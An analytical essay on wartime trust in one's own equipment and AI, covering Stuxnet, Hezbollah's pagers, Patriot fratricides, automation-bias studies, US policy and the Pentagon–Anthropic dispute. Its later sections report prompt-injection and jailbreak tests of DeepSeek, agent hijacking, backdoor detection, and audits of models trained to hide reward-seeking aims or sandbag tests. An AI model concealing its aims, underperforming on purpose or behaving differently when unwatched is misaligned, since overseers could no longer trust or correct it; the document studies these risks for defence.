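Since 2001, several governments and armed groups have discovered that an enemy had altered their equipment. The best-known case was at Natanz, in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium to enrich it. A computer program called Stuxnet, which journalists attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges. In a version that security researchers later analyzed, Stuxnet raised the frequency of the current driving the motors from about 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for fifteen minutes, then weeks later cut it to 2 hertz for fifty minutes. Meanwhile, it played recordings of normal readings on the operators' screens, so the staff saw centrifuges fail with no fault displayed.

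The journalist David Sanger described the Iranian reaction in the *New York Times* in 2012, relying largely on unnamed American officials. The attackers had hoped that the Iranians would blame bad parts, poor engineering or incompetence, and varied the attacks to make a common cause harder to see. This worked at first, and the baffled Iranians dismissed some of their staff. When a few centrifuges failed, they sometimes shut down a whole group of 164 and searched it for signs of sabotage. Eventually they distrusted their instruments so much that they stationed people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw.

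The Iranians had some reason to suspect sabotage. The head of their nuclear agency had said publicly in 2007 that someone had tampered with imported power supplies and that this had destroyed about 50 centrifuges. Even so, much of their early suspicion fell on their own workers and machines. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the enemy-image argument, but it fits Jervis's work on how muddled officials think their own government is. The account may exaggerate how confused the Iranians were, because it comes mainly from the side that had tried to confuse them.

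The observers with radios were a sensible precaution because they gave the managers information that did not pass through the computers, much as radar gave NORAD a check on its satellites. They could show that the instruments were wrong, but not why. The explanation came from abroad, after a security company in Belarus found Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. Researchers in several countries spent months working out what it was for. In October Iran's intelligence minister announced the arrest of several nuclear spies. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemy software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

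The Iranians suspected sabotage before they had proof, but they could not find the cause until outsiders showed them what to look for. Once they knew about the program, they had a reason to clean their computers and look for the people who had let it in. A misaligned control system could have ruined the same centrifuges while reporting normal readings, if its training had rewarded it for good reports. The observers would have noticed the damage too, but there would have been no enemy program for outsiders to find.

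### Hezbollah's pagers

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement allied with Iran, already distrusted its equipment before the next attack. It had begun exchanging fire with Israel in October 2023, and Israeli strikes were killing its commanders. In February 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told his followers to get rid of their mobile phones, warning that the phones were helping Israel. The group relied increasingly on pagers, which are much harder to track because most only receive short messages and transmit nothing.

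Israel had prepared for Hezbollah to inspect its new pagers. Reuters reported in October 2024 that the battery pack contained a thin sheet of plastic explosive between two cells, and a means of igniting it that ordinary X-ray inspection would miss. When the pagers arrived, Hezbollah passed them through airport security scanners to see whether they would set off an alarm, and they did not. Some users noticed that the batteries ran down faster than they should have, but the group kept handing out the pagers until hours before the attack.

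On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed more than 30 people, including children, and wounded about 3,000. According to the *Washington Post*, Hezbollah had been using the walkie-talkies since 2015, and for most of that time Israel had used them only to eavesdrop. Axios reported, citing officials, that Israel had set off the pagers earlier than planned because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the tampering.

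Hezbollah was right to distrust its phones, but its distrust led it to a far more dangerous device. Germans who turned from Enigma to Tunny had run a similar risk. People who give up a suspect device still have to communicate, and they may examine its replacement less carefully because it lacks the fault they know about. A government that banned a rival's AI model might make the same mistake with the domestic model it bought instead.

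The scanners also tested for only one danger, explosives. Hezbollah had thought of that danger in advance, but its enemy had probably foreseen the scanning. The fast-draining batteries were a second clue. If Hezbollah had cut open several of them and compared them with ordinary ones, it might have found the extra layer. As at Natanz, the equipment's odd behaviour was a better warning than the official inspection, but people could easily explain it as poor quality.

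Within a week of the explosions, according to Reuters, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had told all their members to stop using communication devices and begun a large-scale inspection of their equipment. An Iranian security official told the agency that most of it was either made in Iran or imported from China and Russia, so the Guards were mostly checking products from their own country and its friends. They were also investigating their own middle- and senior-ranking members for links with Israel, including by checking their bank accounts and travel histories.

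These drastic measures show how quickly proof of tampering can make an organisation doubt everything it owns. They were also well suited to finding a hidden explosive or an enemy agent, because an inspector can compare a suspect battery with a clean one from the same factory, and an investigator may find an unexplained payment in a bank account. But if an AI became misaligned during its original training, every copy would have the same fault, so inspectors would have no clean copy for comparison. Investigators would also find nothing unusual in its developers' bank accounts.

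## Trust in one's own automated weapons and military AI, 2003 to 2026

The centrifuges at Natanz and Hezbollah's pagers failed because an enemy had altered them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles killed three airmen from their own side with no known enemy interference. The crews had trusted a largely automatic weapon too much, as the army had trained them to do. Researchers have since used experiments and surveys to study how far people trust military AI, but it is harder to find out how a threat affects that trust.

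### Two aircraft shot down

Patriot is an air defence system that detects incoming missiles and aircraft by radar, classifies them by computer, and destroys them with its own missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can hit friendly aircraft by mistake.

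Hawley, a US Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He recalls that the army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles because they arrived too fast for people to manage every step. The army became overconfident after the war, and a paper Hawley wrote in 1992 warning of the risks had no effect.

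On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of its flight path and its failure to answer an identification signal. Programmers had made the flight-path criteria broad enough to cover many kinds of missile from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. Its identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal.

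The operators had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

After this accident, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look. This precaution contributed to the next accident. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley thinks the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. Its missile searched for the non-existent target, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed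 it.

### What the investigators blamed

The British inquiry listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. All of them concerned the coalition's own equipment, rules, training or planning. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three main shortfalls:

- The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. It had done so in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
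- Air defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating would have suited a heavy missile attack, but it did not suit this war.

In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer recognised every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat, it would make about four such mistakes, and nearly a third of its 13 alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same four mistakes would account for fewer than one alarm in 200. Whether it is sensible to trust the computer's alarms therefore depends partly on how many missiles the enemy fires relative to the number of friendly flights.

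The investigators disagreed about how much to blame individuals. Hawley reports that the army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. He thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. According to his article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the board also criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

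Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that earlier software decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the accidents, though operators also made mistakes. Hawley likewise blames decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Hawley had warned of the danger in 1992, so he had a stake in this explanation, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system.

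### How trust in Patriot changed

The Air Force had operational control of the Patriot batteries. After the second accident it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. A ballistic missile would often have arrived before anyone could get approval, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war, though no more ballistic missiles came.

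Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from firing at a target until an operator consents. Instructors also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and the army kept moving operators to other jobs before they were fully proficient. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software and that the Air Force still controlled when Patriot could fire.

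American commanders therefore became suspicious of their own automated weapon in the middle of a war and were willing to do without it. This is good evidence that suspicion of one's own weapons can survive in wartime, but the circumstances favoured it. Missiles that were plainly American had shot down two aircraft, and the service that imposed the restriction did not operate Patriot. The enemy was also too weak to make the restriction dangerous.

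The commanders' doubts were about reliability. The false track that led to the loss of the F-18 was an ordinary fault. The loss of the Tornado was closer to misalignment, because the computer applied its criteria correctly but the criteria did not match what commanders wanted. Investigators could examine those criteria and see that they were too broad. That would have been harder with an AI that had learned its criteria in training, because nobody would have written them down.

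### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists would say the Patriot crews showed automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its record warrants. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine has not raised an alarm. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative.

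*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding includes the same disaster among accidents in which decisions about software were central. Both explanations could be right, since a badly designed display can make correct information easier to ignore.

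The Patriot crew wrongly believed a computer that reported an enemy, while the crew of the *Vincennes* wrongly disbelieved a computer that did not report one. People who expect an attack may trust their machines more when the machines confirm that expectation. Two cases cannot establish this, and Stanislav Petrov is a counterexample, since he refused to believe a Soviet computer that reported American missiles. If this tendency exists, a government at war would be most likely to question its own AI when the AI classified the enemy as harmless.

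A good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with machines that were always highly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. This would make misalignment harder to catch, because a misaligned AI might give good advice for years, and its users would be less and less likely to check its answers by the time it gave a bad one.

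Training does not solve the problem completely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

### Testing trust with pictures of aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the teammate as either extensively tested and trained or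 still undergoing testing and training.

People's knowledge and experience of AI affected how readily they deferred to it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If so, officials who have attended a few briefings may be more trusting than either experts or novices. Because the AI's advice was sometimes right, these figures don't show how often people were wrong to defer to it.

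In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

| Result in easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
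|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice, as a share of all such rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice, as a share of all such rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates in the second row adjust for age, sex, accuracy in practice rounds, attitudes toward AI, and experience with it.

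Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was equally common in both groups. Their figure for aversion is probably much too high. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 altogether, and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which comes to about 519. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. The study is much better evidence about excessive trust than about excessive distrust.

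The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. They worried more than the public about the dangers of AI and were less likely to think it more accurate than people, yet they were much less likely to call it sinister. Kahn and colleagues infer that the cadets doubted AI's accuracy and worried about its consequences, but did not suspect it of malice. Asking how thoroughly a system has been tested is a sensible way to judge its reliability, though it would help against misalignment only if the testers had looked for misalignment.

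Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. Their comparison cannot prove this, because the members of the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested. The cadets were also in no danger when they filled in the online survey, whereas the Patriot crews had been told to trust the system and had a minute to decide whether a missile was coming at them.

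### Distrust of rivals and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom.

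The survey also asked how far respondents trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. If fear of a rival makes people favour AI on their own side, those who distrust the rival should support military AI more. This pattern appeared for only one of the three powers, and only in some countries.

| Power | Countries where distrust went with more support | Countries where trust went with more support |
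|---|---|---|
| Russia | Finland, Germany, Italy, Spain | None |
| China | None | None |
| United States | None | United Kingdom, United States |

The associations with distrust of Russia were weak. In Finland, Italy and Spain, each point of distrust went with about 0.05 points more support, or 0.3 points across the six-point range from complete trust to complete distrust. An equally large difference in how beneficial people thought AI was for society went with 2.7 points more support. Distrust of China had no clear association with support, even in Taiwan. Jungherr and colleagues had not planned this country-by-country comparison in advance, and with 27 combinations of country and power, one or two associations might have appeared by chance.

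An association does not prove that threat causes trust, because something else, such as the news people follow, might affect their views of both Russia and military AI. People can also support military AI without trusting it, if they think their army needs it but doubt that it works. The questions mostly referred to "the military" or to AI systems in general, without specifying whose they were.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who thought AI riskier for society were slightly more supportive of its military use, although the researchers had expected the reverse. The risks included job losses, political manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. This result fits the spiral model better than it fits the idea that people overlook the dangers of AI. Respondents may have reasoned that if AI is so powerful, their country must not leave it to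 its enemies. That would mean some people recognise a danger in AI and want their own army to have it anyway, much as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear officials might. Or people who follow AI closely may expect both more harm and more good from it. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers could test where wartime suspicion falls by telling half the participants that a conflict was getting worse, and separately telling half that the AI advising them came from their own country and the rest that it came from abroad. They could then count how often each group noticed the AI's mistakes. None of these three studies did this. In both aircraft experiments, the AI was always a member of the participant's own team, and the level of danger never changed. Jungherr and colleagues cite research linking perceived competition and adversaries' behaviour to support for military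 AI, but leave future studies to test whether such cues turn worry about AI into support for it.

### Doubts among Chinese defence experts

Some Chinese defence experts have openly criticised their own military's readiness for AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for his 2024 report *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The experts argued that technical problems might keep China from gaining the advantages it wanted from military AI. They worried about the quality of military data, communications networks and testing, and about whether commanders could trust the systems' output.

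Rivalry evidently did not stop these writers from looking for faults at home, and it may have encouraged them. Experts who want to catch up with the United States have a reason to study China's weaknesses, and those who want larger research budgets have a reason to emphasise them. But the articles do not show that Chinese commanders have given up any system because of such doubts, as the US Air Force in effect did with Patriot. The public may not share the experts' caution, since Jungherr and colleagues found more support for military AI in China and Taiwan than in the European countries they surveyed.

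Most of the problems on Bresnick's list concern reliability. The worry about trust is closer to misalignment, because commanders who cannot follow an AI's reasoning may not be able to tell whether it has made a mistake or is pursuing the wrong aim.

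## Government policy on rival and domestic AI, 2025 and 2026

Official policy matters more than the doubts Chinese experts publish about their military's AI, because commanders don't have to act on those doubts, while policy determines which systems agencies test and what they look for. In 2025 and 2026 the United States adopted policies on both Chinese and American AI, and tried to expel Anthropic, one of its own leading suppliers, from military work. That dispute is the main counterexample to the view that a government in a rivalry would suspect only the enemy's AI.

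### Different questions for Chinese and American models

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out the Trump administration's strategy for winning what it calls a race. The White House assigned much of the testing of AI models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

To guard against malice in adversaries' AI systems, the White House told CAISI to check them for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, including backdoors, which are hidden functions that someone can activate later. CAISI was also to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". Here "alignment" meant obedience to a rival government, which is not its usual sense in AI research.

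The White House worried mainly about what people might do with American models. CAISI was to work with developers to find out whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. One reason, quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, was that the risks in American models were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess", so testing American AI was partly a way to study what a future enemy might have. The White House also distrusted the politics of some American developers, and wanted agencies to buy only from those whose models were free of ideological bias.

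It came closest to misalignment in a passage on research. The White House admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and CSET notes that it cited the difficulty of using unpredictable AI where national security is at stake. It proposed a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on three problems:

- interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model
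- control, or keeping a model within limits even if nobody can be sure of its aims
- robustness, or making a model hard to trick

The proposal reflects real doubt about American AI, which rivalry helped to motivate, since the White House wanted the armed forces to be able to use AI more fully. This supports the argument that rival states check their own instruments. But the proposal was for research, and it did not require anyone to examine a particular American model for unintended aims before an agency relied on it.

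### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, can be tricked into following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message instead of their user's. In one test, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American models. In another, CAISI used a common trick for getting round a model's refusals, and the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

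CAISI ran the same tests on the American models for comparison, so it could have found the same weaknesses in them. The choice of tests was less even-handed, because CAISI did not check whether the American models repeated misleading claims by the American government. More importantly, the tests covered threats from outsiders, whether an attacker who hijacks an agent, a user with criminal plans, or a foreign party that shapes the answers. A model could have passed them all while pursuing an aim nobody had given it.

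CAISI did not report finding a backdoor. The weaknesses it found would help any attacker, including an American one, and could easily have come from hurried safety work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

That same month, OpenAI revealed that CAISI had found two serious vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining them with a hijacking attack. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The government was evidently willing to look for faults in American AI, and found one much like those it criticised in DeepSeek's models. It told OpenAI privately but warned the public about DeepSeek. This difference need not reflect an enemy image, because CAISI had a working agreement with OpenAI and none with DeepSeek.

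### "Imperfect alignment" at the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The line that CNAS quotes, from a passage headed "Speed Wins", ranks the risks of "imperfect alignment" below those of moving too slowly.

Hegseth did not define alignment. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" to describe policies that agree with one another, so he could have meant that offices should not wait until their plans fit together. The technical meaning seems likelier in a document about AI models, and CNAS reads it that way. If that is right, Hegseth weighed the risk of misalignment against the danger of falling behind and accepted it.

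The memo's orders left little time to investigate under either reading. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the policies that hold up "rapid experimentation and fielding", and created a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He used the idea of war to justify fewer checks, telling officials to approach trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war".

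He did order one kind of check on American models. Officials had 90 days to develop benchmarks for "objectivity", because he did not want models that developers had tuned to an ideology. He also set a 180-day deadline for every AI contract to permit "any lawful use". So he suspected the developers of American AI of putting their politics or their scruples into it.

### Chinese statements on loss of control

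Chinese officials have discussed loss of control more openly. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework warning that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. President Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for monitoring and early warning systems.

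These statements show that Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger in general terms despite rivalry with the United States. They are weaker evidence of what officials do. The framework is guidance written mainly for civilian AI.

The Chinese vocabulary also covers more than misalignment. The second version of the framework applies "loss of control" to the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons, where the worry is what people might do. At the same Politburo meeting, Xi called for "independent and controllable" chips and software, meaning ones that foreigners could not cut off or interfere with. A few months later, China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. An official who promises controllable AI may therefore mean AI that is protected from American interference.

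### The quarrel over Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed, mostly uncontested history of the Anthropic dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after the Pentagon vetted it for 18 months, far longer than Hegseth's strategy would later allow for bringing in a new model. In July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

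Anthropic's terms had always forbidden military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote the existing laws.

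Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an undisputed account by one of Anthropic's executives, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the model unsafe or open to compromise. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

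Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

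The United States and Israel began bombing Iran the day after the break with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, came in the first week of the war. Hegseth used two laws, which later led to two lawsuits.

### What the Pentagon said it feared

The official case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed its red lines. He described Claude as a black box in the hands of a hostile party and said it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also worried about "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

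Michael cited the company's conduct as grounds for distrust. He complained that its statements to the press were increasingly hostile, and said its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that he was referring to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Press reports in February had linked the comment to the January raid in which American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

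Anthropic replied in court that it could not do what Michael feared. It said that once it had delivered a model, it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down, and that the model could not change by itself. To alter Claude's behaviour, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before deciding whether to use it. The government offered no evidence against this account. By the summer, its lawyers were saying that their true concern was not remote access but "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

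The government has a better argument that does not depend on sabotage. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington appeal. It argued that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. A general planning an attack would reasonably want to know in advance whether a contractor might object. Michael said Anthropic offered in a December meeting to consider exceptions to its red lines if the Pentagon telephoned for permission. Anthropic presumably saw this as flexibility, but an officer might understandably disagree.

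### Two courts disagree

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Her evidence included the government's behaviour. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its powerful new model, and according to news reports the National Security Agency began using it.

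The appeals court in Washington took a different view of the second law and refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas raised the concern that the model was "still unpredictable".

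He wrote the 2–1 decision of 25 September upholding the designation, from which Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the majority decided that Claude's training could itself constrain military operations, even though Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The second law concerns what "any person" might do and does not mention an adversary, and the majority did not require hostile intent. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

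Both rulings stand for now. According to the National Law Review, the Pentagon may still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under the second law, while an injunction from California blocks the broader measures. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case.

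### A suspect supplier

The Pentagon turned against an American AI just before a war and continued to oppose it during the war. This case would refute the argument that wartime suspicion falls on the enemy's AI if that argument meant that a government would never distrust its own side's AI.

But officials' suspicion began with Anthropic and then extended to Claude. The government's records contain no supply-chain concern about the company from before the dispute became public, and no failure by Claude prompted the suspicion. Michael took open disagreement as a sign that secret sabotage might follow, which resembled the fear of a fifth column. If Lin is right that the real motive was punishment, the case is even weaker evidence of how officials judge an AI.

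The technical fears in Michael's memo could have extended to other AI models, since a black box with hidden biases might well be misaligned, whoever made it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. An official who mainly feared opacity would have wanted to examine all of them. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Their silence reassured him about the vendors, but it was no evidence about their models' aims.

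The appeals court went further than the Pentagon's original case by accepting that ordinary training, without a saboteur, could make a model a security risk. If an aligned military system is one that does what its commanders want, a model that shut down mid-operation would count as misaligned. But Katsas was worried about a model with too many scruples, and a model that obeyed every order in training and testing while pursuing some other aim would not look overly constrained.

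The remedy was also better suited to a disloyal supplier than to a misaligned model. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Removing them ends one company's influence, but the next model may be just as poorly understood. The Pentagon did routinely test each version of Claude before use, and Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions". The government did not claim that the audit had found anything. In its written case for the designation, it did not discuss the routine tests or explain why they would miss a hidden bias.

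Anthropic made the clearest statement about misalignment in the case. It told the court that models such as Claude can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. This was part of its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a commercial and moral reputation to protect, so its account of its motives deserves some caution. Even so, it warned the government that Claude was not reliable enough for a certain kind of war, and the government treated the warning as an attempt to seize control of the armed forces.

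### Would tests for tampering find misalignment?

If the Pentagon had investigated Claude thoroughly for sabotage, it might have learned something about misalignment by accident, depending on the test it used.

Some tests for tampering cannot detect misalignment. The simplest is to compare a model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, with that of the developer's original. A mismatch shows that the file has been altered, but the codes will match if the fault dates from the original training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a subtler method, which searches for a secret phrase that makes a poisoned model misbehave. It relies on such models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. A model that had become misaligned without an attacker would contain no such examples.

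Testing a rival's AI for security risks can also uncover misalignment. In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported on code written by DeepSeek's R1 model. In ordinary cases, 19 per cent of the code had serious security flaws. When the researchers said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code, although the increase looks like sabotage of people the Chinese government dislikes. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line might have had an unintended side effect. If so, the increase was a case of misalignment.

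For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, including by exploiting that system's known errors. The model did not reveal this aim when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data discovered the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

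*AuditBench* (2026) extends this to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One is secret loyalty to a particular country, which a counter-intelligence officer would want to find, and another is excessive deference to the user, which could easily arise by accident. An automated investigator used the same tools on every model, but its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a tool that works on one model may fail on another with the same fault.

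In all these experiments, the researchers planted the hidden aim themselves, so the investigators were examining models that had been tampered with. The results are good evidence that an audit can find a deliberately planted aim, but less direct evidence that it would find an accidental one, which might be vaguer or leave fewer traces in the training data.

A model might also conceal what it can do. The British government's AI Security Institute studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues. One team trained some models to do badly on tests deliberately, and another tried to tell them from honest ones but could not do so reliably. The most promising method was to train a suspect model briefly on correct answers and see whether its performance jumped, but honest models sometimes improved too. The study is a rare example of a government body looking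 directly for the sort of deception that a misaligned AI might practise, though it was done in a laboratory in peacetime.

More ordinary testing might not help. Suppose a model misbehaves at random on one prompt in 10,000. Testers who try 1,000 prompts have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing this, while those who try 30,000 have about a 95 per cent chance. But if the model misbehaves only when it can tell that nobody is testing it, testers may find nothing even after a million prompts. Examining its internal workings would then be more useful, as it was for the three successful teams.

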